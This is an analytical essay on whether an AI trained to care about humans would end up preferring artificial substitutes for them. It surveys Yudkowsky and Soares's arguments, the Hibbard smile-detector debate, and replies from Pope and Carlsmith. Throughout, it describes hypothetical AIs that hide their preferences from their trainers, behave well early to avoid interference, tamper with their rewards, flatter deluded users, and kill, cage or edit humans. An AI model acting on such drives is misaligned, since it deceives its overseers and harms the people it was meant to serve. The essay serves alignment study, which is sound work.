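# Would an AI that cares about humans prefer artificial substitutes for them?

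## The claim and the ideas behind it

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence pursue the aims its makers intend. Many of the dangers that people in the field discuss involve systems with no concern for humans. Another possibility is that an AI really does care about humans and still ends up with no use for them. The best-known proponents of this idea are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They set out a version of it in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a web page accompanying their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

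The claim is that an AI trained to care about people would prefer artificial substitutes once it could make them. Suppose a company trains a chatbot on millions of conversations to be good to its users, and the training works in the sense that the chatbot comes to favour warm, useful conversations and the people who take part in them. Later it becomes far more capable. It can run factories, design organisms and simulate whole societies, and it has to choose what to fill its world with. The people it learned from are tired, distracted and sometimes rude, and they log off. It could instead make companions who are always delighted, always need the kind of help it likes to give, and never leave. According to the claim, it would choose the companions because training gave it a liking for features that went with people, and the companions would have more of those features than any living person.

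The book tells a similar story about an imaginary chatbot called Mink, trained to keep users chatting. In one version, as Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2025) summarises it, Mink comes to prefer synthetic chat partners, kills all humans and spends the rest of time talking to AIs it has built to be perfect company. Yudkowsky and Soares mean the story as a parable and expect reality to be much messier.

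Learned regard is whatever in a trained AI makes it favour outcomes or actions that are good for people, in the form that training gave it. A substitute is anything that satisfies this regard other than an existing, unaltered person. Neither term implies that the AI feels anything. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (Soares, 2023) similarly uses "caring about outcomes" to mean that an AI steers the world into a narrow range of results, whatever goes on inside it.

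### How training shapes a model

*Superintelligence's goals are likely to be random* describes a modern AI model for lay readers as billions to trillions of numbers with simple arithmetic operations between them. These numbers, called parameters, start out more or less random. The model takes in a stretch of text and predicts what comes next, and a procedure called gradient descent then shifts the parameters slightly to make the right continuation more likely. After enough repetitions, the model can write essays and do mathematics.

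Further training turns this text predictor into an assistant. In *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*, a podcast interview with Soares, Greenberg (2025) describes the usual steps. People write examples of good answers for the model to learn from, or compare two answers and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict which answers people will prefer, and developers use its predictions as a reward to adjust the first model. Soares adds a newer step, in which the model works through a long chain of reasoning and developers reinforce the chains that reach a correct solution.

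No one writes a goal into the model. If a model tries to escape from a test environment, Soares says, its engineers cannot find the line of code that makes it escape and switch it off. They can see what the model does and adjust its parameters to make behaviour they like more frequent, but they cannot reward a motive directly. Benjamin Todd makes this point about honesty in *Why AI won't do what we want by default*, where he says developers can only reward what looks like honesty to them.

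In *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was...*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI trained to paint a barn red. It may end up liking red barns, bright colours, smooth and regular movements of its arm, approving looks from the owner, or some mixture of these. Each of these preferences gets the barn painted and earns the same reward, and they lead to different behaviour only when the AI has something other than barns to paint.

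In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that training data rarely separates what helps a person from what makes the person say it helped, and they think models have in practice learned to pursue approval. Their evidence is that some chatbots in 2025 flattered users who were losing touch with reality and fed their delusions, even though the same models, when asked in the abstract, would say that such a person should get some sleep. This is decent evidence of a gap between what developers wanted and what training produced, but not that an AI would prefer artificial substitutes for humans, since the users were real people and no model in those cases chose anything else over them.

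### Peaks, options and the sweet tooth

An AI's preference over outcomes is a ranking of the ways the world could turn out, and this ranking guides what the AI does. The AI's option space is everything it could bring about, which grows with its abilities. Its optimum, or peak, is the highest-ranked outcome in that space.

An AI's favourite outcome can change when it gets more options, even if its preferences stay the same. Suppose the AI gives each outcome *x* a score *u*(*x*), and its options widen from a set *A* to a larger set *B* that contains everything in *A*. The best score in *B* is at least as high as the best in *A*, because all the old options are still there. But the outcome with the best score may be one of the new ones, and it need not resemble the old favourite. Nobody knows how far the options might widen. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, writing about the separate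 problem of how to give a superintelligent AI sensible instructions, thinks it would probably have options that humans could not have imagined.

Human taste is the usual example. Natural selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, or success in passing on one's genes, including through relatives. If that was the training target, people mostly did not adopt it as their own goal. Yudkowsky and Soares once asked an online audience whether they would pay a dollar for a million children to be born the next year, each carrying one of their chromosomes. A creature that wanted fitness for its own sake would readily accept, since the offer is genetically equivalent to about 21,739 complete copies of oneself, but roughly 49 per cent of more than 1,500 respondents declined. They warn against taking the poll seriously, because Yudkowsky's Twitter followers are not a representative sample and the offer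 came from a "shady superbeing".

People have a collection of tastes that used to go along with fitness, and the taste for sugar is the clearest example. In the wild, sweetness signaled ripe fruit and calories. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that genes could link an existing reward system to the tongue much more easily than to a concept of nutrition, because animals had to eat long before they could understand food. So sweetness became a correlate of nutrition, meaning a feature that accompanied the intended target during training but can occur without it later.

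Once people learned to refine sugar, they could make food sweeter than anything in the wild. The author Nicklas Brendborg, quoted in Gulf Today's *How to calm down an overstimulated brain* (2026), compares strawberries with strawberry-flavoured sweets. He says humans evolved no upper limit on their liking for sweetness because wild food was never sweet enough for them to need one. The sweets are a superstimulus (or supernormal stimulus), an artificial object that triggers a response more strongly than the natural object for which the response evolved. In *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization* (2007), Yudkowsky calls the candy bar a superstimulus. It contains more concentrated sugar, salt and fat than anything a hunter-gatherer could have found.

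Human taste stayed the same as the range of available foods grew. Foragers with a modern sweet tooth ate well, so someone observing early humans would have had little reason to expect trouble, except perhaps for their enthusiasm for honeycomb, which Soares suggests as the one available hint. The observer would not have predicted ice cream, which people like frozen but not melted, even though the calories are the same. Soares expects an AI's preferences to have equally specific quirks, so he and Yudkowsky do not claim to know what the substitutes would look like. The sweet tooth is a single case, and writers choose it because it went wrong. It shows that a taste can stop leading to what it once did when the options multiply, but not how often this happens.

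### What the claim is not

An AI that prefers substitutes for humans is different from one that does not care about people at all. Soares compares the fate of humans under an indifferent AI to that of ants under a skyscraper, whose builders bear the ants no malice but need the ground. He and Yudkowsky expect something closer to this indifference. They list ways in which an AI could care about humans slightly wrongly, but add that they do not expect AI to get even that far. The argument about substitutes is addressed to people who hope for partial success, and it begins by granting that training instils some regard for humans.

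Reward tampering is also a separate problem. An AI that tampers with its reward values the score itself, so it would take over whatever channel delivers the thumbs-up and hold it at the maximum. A perfect synthetic companion would interest it no more than a real person. In the food analogy, tampering is like running an electric current through the brain's reward circuitry, whereas the AI in the main claim is like someone eating ice cream. Some cases are harder to classify. Alexander reports another version of the Mink story in which strings of nonsense trigger the chatbot's detector for good conversation more strongly than conversation does, so it spends eternity having other AIs send it nonsense. The senders are odd substitutes for humans if Mink values the messages, but Mink is tampering if it values the reading on its own detector.

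The AI in this claim really does care, but about the wrong thing. This differs from an AI that only pretends to care, which could behave kindly in training because kindness keeps its makers satisfied or because it is playing a part. Yudkowsky and Soares remark in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* that a model that plays a grizzled sea captain does not turn into one. While an AI that really cares is weak, people may well be the best thing within its reach, so it can be sincere if it tells its makers that it values them. Alexander compares it to a woman who has never heard of opioids and would be telling the truth if she said she wanted the normal things in life. Sincerity is therefore little protection, and a working lie detector would find nothing until the AI had some idea of what it would rather have. After that, it could also start to pretend, as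 Mink does in the book when it hides its preferences from the company that trains it.

### What could stand in for people

Substitutes come in three kinds: artefacts that never were people, newly made human-like beings, and living people whom the AI has edited to suit.

Mink's chat partners are artefacts, at least if they aren't conscious. So is any doll or program that shows delight without feeling it. An artefact need not even look human if the AI values something that humans merely happened to supply. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* that an AI that valued fascination would probably have better options than us.

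Newly made beings might have minds as real as anyone's. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay ends with Simon Funk's online novel *After Life*, in which biological humanity is going to disappear because artificial children are cuter, sweeter and more fun to raise than real ones. Simulated people belong in this group if they have minds; otherwise they belong with the artefacts. A scan of a living person's brain is harder to classify. Philosophers haven't settled whether such a copy would be the same person, and whether it counts as a substitute depends on the answer.

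Soares uses dogs to illustrate how an AI might edit people. Humans somewhat liked wolves and, over many generations, bred them into something they liked more. He suspects that people with enough technology would change the rest of nature too, for example by removing the parasites that eat their way out of living mammals. An AI that wanted to keep humanity could likewise want to make its own improvements to people. No sharp line separates editing from changes that people welcome, such as medicine and schooling, but editing becomes substitution when the changes serve the AI's preferences instead of the person's.

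Caring about humans in a particular way may rule out one kind of substitute but allow another. An AI that insists on real minds would not want mindless puppets, but it might be glad of minds built to a better design. An AI attached to the particular people now alive would not replace them, but it could still want them to be more cheerful, or more grateful for its help.

### Where the positions divide

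Whether an AI that really cares about people would end up preferring substitutes depends on what training makes it value, what would satisfy that value most, and whether the AI would try to bring that about. The claim holds only if all three answers favor substitutes over people.

Yudkowsky and Soares think it would. They argue that training gives an AI preferences that correlate with caring about humans, that something other than people satisfies those preferences best, and that a sufficiently capable AI will pursue that thing instead. They write that people can flourish in a world reshaped by such an AI only if flourishing people are part of the outcome it most prefers among those it can reach.

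Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about what training makes an AI value. He argues in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that evolution could not tie early humans' rewards to inclusive genetic fitness because they had no concept of it, whereas AI systems encounter human values directly during training, so training can target those values. Yudkowsky and Soares concede in *If AIs are trained on human data* that such data makes human concepts more salient to a model, but they think it does little to determine what the model pursues. They write in *Will AI treat us as its "parents"?* that an AI could understand exactly what people mean by filial responsibility and still care about a very different version of its own. Whether an AI would prefer artificial substitutes then depends largely on its "realness weight", which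 is how strongly it values something being an actual person, apart from how that thing looks and behaves. If this weight is large enough compared with everything else the AI likes about people, the thing it most prefers will no longer be an artefact.

The other reply can accept Yudkowsky and Soares's view of what the AI would most prefer. Some motivations are about the act itself, such as whether it harms someone, rather than how the resulting states of the world rank. An AI with this kind of motivation might like synthetic company best and still refuse to get rid of people to have it. Concern about the AI's strange drives therefore need not lead to despair about its conduct. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, grants that the concern about alien drives has "real force" but is less worried by it than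 Yudkowsky and Soares are.

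## The case that learned regard peaks on substitutes

### Hibbard's machine and the tiny mannequins

The argument began more than twenty years ago as a criticism of one particular design. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), a column for the journal *Computer Graphics*, Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison asked how people could live safely with machines far cleverer than themselves. He distrusted rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, because rules are ambiguous and he could imagine a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes, so he wanted to give machines emotions instead. Engineers would first train a fairly simple system to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then hard-wire the result into a more powerful machine as its source of reward. People's happiness would reinforce whatever the machine had been doing, and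 their unhappiness would discourage it. Hibbard described this emotion as "unconditional love for all humans".

He foresaw some of the ways this could go wrong, but he did not discuss happy faces that don't belong to real people. He saw that a machine that maximised average happiness might learn to let unhappy people die, so he took as his model a mother who values each of her children and puts her effort where they need it.

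Yudkowsky raised the problem of artificial substitutes for people in a May 2003 message to the SL4 mailing list. *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003) quoted and answered it the next day. Yudkowsky wrote that a drug that kept people euphoric would satisfy Hibbard's machine, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". His message contains most of the later argument about substitutes, including the claim that the machine would seem to work as long as it couldn't replace people with mannequins, or expected to lose the fight if it tried.

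Hibbard replied that an intelligent mind builds a model of the world rather than merely chasing immediate stimuli, and learns from that model that human happiness goes with family, freedom, friends and worthwhile work. Babies love their mothers because of warmth, milk and touch, and as they learn, these simple values grow into an attachment to the mother herself. He offered himself as an example, saying that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice moves him, yet he has never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

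The example is a good one because, if Yudkowsky is right, a man who is moved by a sound should settle for a recording of it. But the machine of 2001 differs from Hibbard in that its reward comes from a fixed detector, and it uses its model of the world to predict which actions will set the detector off. With a better model, it would learn that mannequins set the detector off too. It would end up like Hibbard only if it came to pursue the richer values it had learned instead of the detector's output. Hibbard asserted that this happens in any truly intelligent AI, but he did not explain how.

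### Telling things apart and sorting them

Three years later Yudkowsky used Hibbard's column as a cautionary example in a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book that Nick Bostrom was editing. He asked whether an AI with a hard-wired smile detector would fill the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley-faces.

Hibbard (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, answered that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build recognition more accurate than a human's, which tiny smiley-faces would not fool. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he added that Yudkowsky had contradicted himself by imagining an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley-face from a human face.

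In *Re: Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) agreed that a superintelligence could easily tell the two apart, but he worried about how it would sort them. *Magical Categories*, his later essay on the dispute, gives a small example. Trainers show an AI three smiles, labeled good, and an assortment of frowns, cats, a boat and a car, labeled bad. The AI grows into a superintelligence and meets a fourth smile, more frowns and cats, some galaxies, two nanofactories and two molecular smiley-faces. It could accept only the fourth smile, or it could also accept both smiley-faces. Both ways of sorting agree with every label the trainers gave, so the AI cannot learn from the labels that one way is a mistake.

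The essay also counts the ways to divide images into good and bad. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 such images and 2^(2^65,536) ways to divide them. Each label rules out half of the remaining divisions, so a hundred labelled photographs still leave 2^(2^65,536 − 100). A learner's choice among these depends on its inductive bias, meaning its built-in tendency to generalise in some ways and not others.

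Yudkowsky uses an old story about the US Army to illustrate a bias that does not match its users' wishes. Researchers trained a neural network on fifty photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and fifty of trees alone, and it correctly sorted another hundred photographs. But the Pentagon found that it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. The story explains the worry but is not evidence for it, and it may be a legend. Yudkowsky (2012) reported in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* that he could find no first-hand account of it.

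Yudkowsky is right that there is no contradiction. People can tell butter from margarine and still happily spread either on toast. His count of possible sortings is weaker evidence, because nearly all of them are noise that no real learner would arrive at, and the number that fit the labels doesn't determine how likely a bad one is. Hibbard noted that face-recognition systems were already good at identifying people in surveillance video. His simple remedy for smiley-faces was to train on the difference between them and human faces, which even a basic network can learn.

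Yudkowsky thinks nobody could list all the borderline cases in advance. Once the trainers have ruled out smiley-faces, the next candidate might be a very realistic tiny sculpture of a face. Some cases also raise moral questions that nobody had faced when the trainers wrote their labels. His example is Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American woman on life support. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach an AI whether switching off her life support would be murder, because nobody then was on life support. Lifelike artificial people are a similar case, because no society has yet had to decide which of them count.

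Even if an AI accepted exactly the smiles that Hibbard would accept, Yudkowsky expects that it would wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start making copies. Smiles only correlate with happiness, and a person altered this way can smile without being happy. One reader of the essay added that if the AI's score simply counts smiles, the few it gets by pleasing its programmers are trivial next to what it could manufacture later, so a far-sighted AI would behave well at first mainly to keep the programmers from interfering.

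### The two-layer revision

Hibbard also complained that Yudkowsky was attacking a design that Hibbard had given up. His 2004 paper, *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research*, proposed two learning processes. The first learns to recognise humans and their happiness, with agreement from the people it currently recognises as reinforcement. The second learns how to act, with the happiness that the first recognises in people as reinforcement. Because the first process never stops learning, people could keep correcting it as the world changed.

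As further safeguards, the machine in the 2004 design would give heavy weight to long-term happiness, so as not to sacrifice it for momentary pleasure, and would probably give more weight to unhappiness than to happiness. It might also keep counting the dead, at the lowest possible score, so that it gained nothing by killing unhappy people.

Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference between the two designs. He now imagined tiny molecular speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" in place of smiley-faces. He is right that the old weakness remains, because the machine must still learn from examples to recognise agreement. The design is also circular, because the people the machine recognises help to decide what it will recognise as a person. If it once admitted a few artefacts that always agreed with it, they would help to admit more. But living people could object while the machine was still weak and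 its mistakes were small, which Hibbard's first design did not allow. Neither man showed whether years of such correction would keep the artefacts out.

Counting the dead penalizes the machine for replacing people, but the size of the penalty depends on how the machine combines its scores. If it adds them up, replacing about eight billion people with a quintillion happy mannequins raises the total unless each death counts for more than about 125 million mannequin smiles. Hibbard suggested averaging in 2006 to remove the incentive simply to multiply people, but averaging does not help here, because counting eight billion dead people as miserable hardly lowers the average of a quintillion happy mannequins. These calculations assume that the machine would take the mannequins for people, and Hibbard denied that it would.

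The philosopher Colin Allen raised a different objection in a comment published with Yudkowsky's 2012 chapter. He objected that Yudkowsky describes a neural network and then asks the reader to flash forward to a superhuman AI, without explaining what happens in between. Allen thought the dangers might depend on how the AI developed, for example through explicit reasoning or through lower-level processes that nobody spells out. Whether the smile detector's crude standard would remain central to a mind that had outgrown it depends on how that mind grows, which the example doesn't describe.

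### Whatever training leaves behind

Yudkowsky was still using the example in his contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), in which developers show an AI examples of happy, smiling humans. At first the AI makes real people smile, so the method appears to pass its tests, but later it fills the universe with molecular smiley-faces. The AI companies of the 2020s do not hard-wire a smile detector into their models, however, so the argument's proponents needed a new account of where the wrong standard would come from.

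Soares writes in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* that he expects powerful AIs to steer towards particular outcomes, because that is what people are trying to build. Very few possible futures contain a cancer cure printed on a sheet of paper, for example, and an AI can reach one only if it keeps steering towards it through a long series of surprises. He expects AIs to care about "correlates of the training signal in weird and specific ways" rather than the outcomes that developers ask for, or even the ones they train for. He again cites the evolution of human taste as evidence.

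On this account, Hibbard's defence no longer works. He could promise a better detector because his engineers would build it as a separate part, but nobody builds a modern model's preferences that way. The smiley-face is also a less apt example now, since it was a crude stand-in for happiness, chosen to make a point. Modern training rewards many kinds of good behaviour, and a correlate that fits all of them has to be much closer to real regard for people than a smiley-face is to a face.

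Soares told Greenberg that helpful behaviour in training is no evidence either way about whether an AI cares about the right things, because an AI that cares about strange things that happen to overlap with them would also look helpful. He compares this to watching early humans, who would have had more children as they became cleverer whether they really wanted descendants or would one day invent birth control. When Greenberg pointed to the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-5, Soares answered that one has to look at cases where the two theories make different predictions. He thinks the chatbots that fed users' delusions are some evidence for strange drives.

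"No evidence" is too strong. If odd failures support the theory of strange drives, a long run of varied tests without such failures must count against it, at least a little. His point is much stronger for choices that an AI has never had. No chatbot in training could fill a planet with artificial users, so its conduct towards real ones is weak evidence of what it would do with that option. Soares illustrates the difference with an imaginary dictator called Bob. People might let Bob play at ruling a town and watch whether he abuses his power. But he knows the townspeople can still beat him up, so the trial is a poor guide to what he would do with an army.

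### Symmetry, chickens and conversation

An AI with strange preferences might keep people around if people happened to satisfy those preferences. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber argued that an AI with a taste for simplicity would love humans because humans are good at simplifying things, and the AI company xAI has hoped that an AI devoted to truth and curiosity would value us as a source of both. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, a page of the online supplement to their book. They use symmetry as their example because it sounds less noble than truth or beauty, which makes it easier to think about clearly.

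An AI that wanted symmetry could get some from humans, who are bilaterally symmetrical and make a lot of car wheels, but it could get more by rearranging the same atoms. Even if it had a peculiar notion of symmetry that ranked humans very highly, the people now alive would not be the most symmetrical humans possible, so the AI would clone the most symmetrical person it could find or engineer more symmetrical ones. It would have no reason to let them run around, since it could keep more of them by using fewer resources to store each one.

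Farming has gone through similar steps. People wanted eggs and had no better source than hens, so factory farms kept hens in whatever conditions produced the cheapest eggs. Farmers also bred chickens to lay faster and grow more meat, and some chickens now have breasts so large that they cannot walk. Cattle farmers do not let their animals choose mates. Several companies are now trying to make beef without the cow, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect that people would keep far fewer cows if they were better at rearranging atoms.

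The stories about the chatbot Mink follow the same pattern. In the simplest version, as Alexander retells it, Mink puts humans in cages and forces them to chat day and night and to express constant delight, which parallels the factory farm. When Mink comes to prefer synthetic partners, it no longer needs the humans, just as synthetic beef would remove the need for cows. In a stranger version, Mink prefers angry partners to happy ones, which is meant to show how far a preference can drift from anything its makers would have guessed.

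The supplement's most explicit statement about human-like substitutes concerns truth. Yudkowsky and Soares write that if an AI happened to value the kinds of truths that people tend to express, the best way to get more of them "wouldn't be by keeping humans around" to produce human-style conversations. They give no separate argument for this, but it hardly needs one now that language models produce millions of human-style conversations.

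These examples work well against anyone who expects an AI to keep people for what they produce. Learned regard is a harder case because it is at least partly about the people themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that some people campaign against cruel farms because they care about the chickens and not only about the eggs. An AI that cared directly about human welfare could likewise treat humans well. The symmetry example is therefore not enough for the argument about learned regard, which still has to show that the kind of caring that training produces would go wrong in the same way.

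### An AI that keeps people and edits them

On another page of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI with one drive a little like curiosity and another a little like the wish to conserve nature. Observers might find these drives encouragingly humane. But once the AI became superintelligent, it might devote most of its resources to its own odd sort of curiosity and preserve a version of humanity that it had edited to be more palatable.

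One objection is that an AI could have millions of preferences. If just one of them was for free people to get what they want, and the AI spent a billionth of the universe on it, people would still do very well. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt this because preferences interfere with each other. For example, the wish to rid nature of parasites interferes with the wish to preserve it.

A formula makes the interference easier to see, though Yudkowsky and Soares do not use one. Let the AI's overall score be *O* + ε*P*, where *P* measures how far free people get what they want, *O* covers everything else the AI cares about, and ε is one millionth. The hopeful reader expects the AI to do what it can for *O* and then spare a little for *P*. But *O* may also depend on what people are like, such as how tidy or predictable they are. When the AI chooses which version of humanity to keep, a gain of 1 on *O*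 then outweighs any loss of less than a million on *P*. The hopeful reader is right only if *O* does not depend on what people are like, in which case even a tiny ε would tip the choice in people's favour.

The preference itself could also take many forms. Yudkowsky and Soares give several examples, which they don't intend as predictions. An AI that wanted people to get what they want might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or steer their development towards its own tastes. It might count nematodes as people and build a paradise for them, since they are the most numerous animals.

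A single missing value could spoil the outcome. An AI that shared every human value except the love of novelty might find the best possible day and repeat it for ever. This example is not presented as plausible, because engineers who could get everything else right would probably notice the omission in time. It illustrates the easily confused difference between having all human values at a low weight and having only some of them. An AI with all of them at a low weight might look after people once it had satisfied its other wants, while an AI with only some might never make anything that people would recognise as a good life.

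This is the background to their claim that people will flourish only if flourishing people are part of the AI's optimum. That is close to a truism for an AI that always brings about its favourite outcome. It becomes alarming when combined with the further claim that very few preferences have flourishing people at their peak. This is surely true of preferences picked at random, since flourishing people are not the best solution to most problems. But developers who train an AI to treat people well are not picking at random, so the rarity of good preferences among all possible ones is little evidence of how often training would produce one.

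### The argument in steps

Put together, the argument has six premises.

1. A sufficiently capable AI acts as though it cares about outcomes. Soares argues for this from what developers are trying to build.
2. Training gives the AI preferences for correlates of what its developers wanted. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for this mainly from human evolution and from chatbots that flatter their users. Critics such as Pope reject the comparison with evolution.
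3. Nothing in training separates these correlates from real people. Yudkowsky's example of the smiles and smiley-faces supports this, and no AI in training has really had the power to replace humanity. Whether descriptions of such choices in the training data could do the same job is open to dispute.
4. With enough power, the AI can make things that have more of the correlates than any existing person, or as much at a lower cost. The examples of symmetry, eggs and beef all support this, and it is the best-supported premise.
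5. Nothing else that the AI values about existing people makes up the difference. Yudkowsky and Soares defend this only indirectly. They argue that the right kind of caring is a narrow target, and they add that even an AI that started out with it would probably lose it when it began to reflect on itself and change its own design. For the most part they assume it.
6. The AI brings about the outcome it most prefers, and nobody stops it. The passages about substitutes take this for granted.

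If all six premises are true, the AI replaces the people now alive or edits them to suit its tastes. A sceptic can accept that the AI has strange tastes and great power and still reject the fifth or sixth premise.

### How much realness has to count

A small calculation shows how much depends on the value that the AI puts on real people as such. The example is invented for illustration and does not come from Yudkowsky, Soares or their critics. Suppose that an AI's regard for a conversation partner is

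regard = warmth + *k* × realness

The AI's regard for a partner is the partner's warmth plus *k* times the partner's realness. Warmth stands for everything the AI likes about how the partner looks and behaves, and realness is 1 for a person and 0 for an artefact. A typical person has a warmth of 0.8 and so scores 0.8 + *k*. A purpose-built artefact has a warmth of 5 and so scores 5. The AI prefers the person only if *k* is greater than 4.2.

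Training does not reveal whether it is. Every warm partner the AI met in training was a real person, so *k* added the same amount to every score. A partner of warmth 0.8 outscored one of warmth 0.6 by 0.2 whether *k* was 0 or 1,000, so the AI made the same choice either way. More data of the same kind would not help. Suppose the AI preferred a rude user with a warmth of −0.5 to having no partner, which scores 0. This would show that something worth more than 0.5 came with every partner, but it could be the partner's realness or just having someone to talk to. Telling these apart would require giving the AI real choices between people and convincing artefacts.

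An undetermined *k* could still be large. The learning procedure will settle on some value, and its inductive bias will determine that value if the data do not. Adding warmth and realness is also an assumption, and the result could be quite different if they combined in another way.

How large *k* must be for the AI to prefer a person also depends on how the AI treats very high levels of warmth and on the resources each option requires. Suppose warmth above 1 adds nothing to the score. The artefact then scores only 1, and the AI prefers the person if *k* is greater than 0.2. Now suppose that 100 artefacts require the same resources as one person, and that the AI adds up its regard for each of them.

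| Warmth | Artefacts for the price of one person | Artefacts' total | Person's score | The person wins if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 1 | 5 | 0.8 + *k* | *k* > 4.2 |
| Capped at 1 each | 1 | 1 | 0.8 + *k* | *k* > 0.2 |
| Capped at 1 each | 100 | 100 | 0.8 + *k* | *k* > 99.2 |
| No cap | 100 | 500 | 0.8 + *k* | *k* > 499.2 |

With the cap, a modest attachment to real people is enough to protect them if people and artefacts require equal resources. If artefacts require a hundredth of the resources, the same AI with the same cap keeps a person only if it values their being real at least 124 times as much as all of their warmth.

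## The case that training can aim at people more directly than evolution could

Training data that contain only real people are consistent with any realness weight, so the value of *k* in the worked example above depends on how the learner generalises. Yudkowsky and Soares expect learners to generalise badly here, and their main evidence is human evolution. Their critics say evolution is a poor model of how developers train an AI. If the critics are right, the sweet tooth is weak evidence about what an AI would value, and training might make an AI care about people themselves.

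### Why people like ice cream

Pope divides any learning system, whether a brain or an AI model, into three levels.

| What the level does | In people | In AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Sets up the learning process | Genome | Training code |
| Holds what the learner has learned | Connections between brain cells | Weights, another name for parameters |
| Applies it to the present situation | Activity of brain cells | Activations, the temporary numbers a model computes from its input |

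Natural selection acts on the genome and cannot pass on a person's skills or tastes, which each generation has to learn afresh, partly from its elders. Gradient descent, by contrast, acts directly on a model's weights. Another critic says that evolution "grows hyperparameters for minds" rather than minds themselves. Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose before training begins.

On this view, the taste for ice cream is an ordinary result of learning. Evolution wired the brain to reward sweet and fatty food, so eating ice cream makes a person keener to eat it again. A forager and a modern shopper are two copies of the same learner, trained from birth on different food, whereas the worry about AI is that a single model will behave differently after training than during it. Pope expects two systems trained on different data to diverge more than one system does when its surroundings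 change, so he thinks the comparison with evolution makes AI look less predictable than it is.

Pope concludes that developers should not reward an AI for bad actions. An AI would go wrong as people did with ice cream only if it did the bad thing during training and was rewarded for it. He grants that this is hard to prevent, because the reward often comes from a second model whose exact criteria nobody knows.

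Defenders of the comparison think this restates the problem, since a developer who always rewarded the right things would have little left to solve. Taste was a decent guide to food while the available food was wild, but the body had no way to withhold the reward when ice cream arrived. An AI that keeps learning after release would be in a similar position, because the reward mechanism its developers chose would respond to experiences they didn't choose. As long as developers remain in charge of the AI's training, they can address this by stopping it from learning on the job, logging whatever surprises it, and retraining it later on data that people have checked.

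We can draw the same lesson from a thought experiment without evolution. A designer deliberately builds the human brain 100,000 years ago so that people will have many descendants. She gives them pain so that they avoid injury, a reward for sweetness when they are hungry, and an urge to explore. She tests the design on the savannah and leaves. When she returns, people are exploring video games indoors, taking drugs to blunt the hunger she gave them, and refusing to walk under ladders. She chose every reward for a sensible reason but did not foresee what people would come to want. The designer stands for the AI's programmers and a human lifetime for the AI's training, so the analogy fits Pope's three levels.

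People can also come to like correlates of what they value within a single lifetime. A child whose family sat happily round the fire on wet evenings may grow up to enjoy rain even when alone. An AI might similarly come to like being thanked, because thanks usually came from people it had helped.

Pope's objection weakens the case for a low realness weight. The ice-cream mechanism works only if the superstimulus appears during training and is rewarded there. An AI that has dealt only with real users has never been rewarded for engaging with artefacts, so it would later prefer them only if its existing preferences happened to extend to them. The ice-cream example is little help in judging how likely that is. But the mechanism could operate in full if developers trained a model partly on simulated users and rewarded it equally for treating them well. Unless the model mistook the simulations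 for real people, it would learn a realness weight, *k*, of zero.

### Concepts that come before motives

The critics' second argument is about what a learner already understands when its motives form. Early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so Pope compares evolution's influence on their values to steering a plane to an airport by adjusting the shape of its fuselage at take-off, without knowing where the airport is. He thinks it would be an enormous coincidence if the rewards that evolved in early humans also made people value fitness once biologists had described it.

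Language models learn in a different order. Carlsmith points out in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that a model needs to grasp what people mean by helpfulness and honesty very early, because it starts by predicting human writing. Developers reward it for acting as an assistant only later, when it already has a concept of helpfulness that the reward can strengthen. The same goes for the concept of a person. Carlsmith adds that researchers who look inside models often find representations that people can understand, though he warns that these are also the ones researchers are most likely to find and report.

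He concludes only that learning human concepts early makes a model's motives more likely to use them. He still finds it plausible that fully understanding today's models would reveal quite alien drives. He places more hope in an AI having motives that reject harmful acts than in it wanting the same future as people do.

A model can have a concept without caring about it. Before developers turn it into an assistant, a language model can play a vicious character as readily as a kind one, and it could still do so if it had memorised its developer's statement of good values. Further training can connect a concept to behaviour. For example, some models recognise when a distressed user is voicing a delusion and gently question it. This is evidence that training can make human concepts influence what a model does, but it doesn't show which concept is responsible. The model could be responding to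 a person in distress or to distressed-sounding text, which an artefact can also produce.

Yudkowsky has suggested how a concept of humans could itself lead to substitutes. On the podcast Pope was answering, he offered a "very unreliable wild guess" that a model trained hard to predict humans might end up liking tiny pseudo-humans, which would meet its definition of a human and be much easier to predict.

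Pope replies that training a system to do something rarely makes the system want to do it. Human brains, for example, constantly predict what the eyes will see next, but people don't sit in dark rooms to make those predictions come true. Pope later admitted that he had overstated this. The brain may use signals about its own activity as rewards, and a person who has often been surprised just before something bad happened may start to dislike unpredictable places. His reply is also stronger for a pure text predictor than for an assistant, because developers then train an assistant with rewards, and most of its learned regard for people would come from that later stage.

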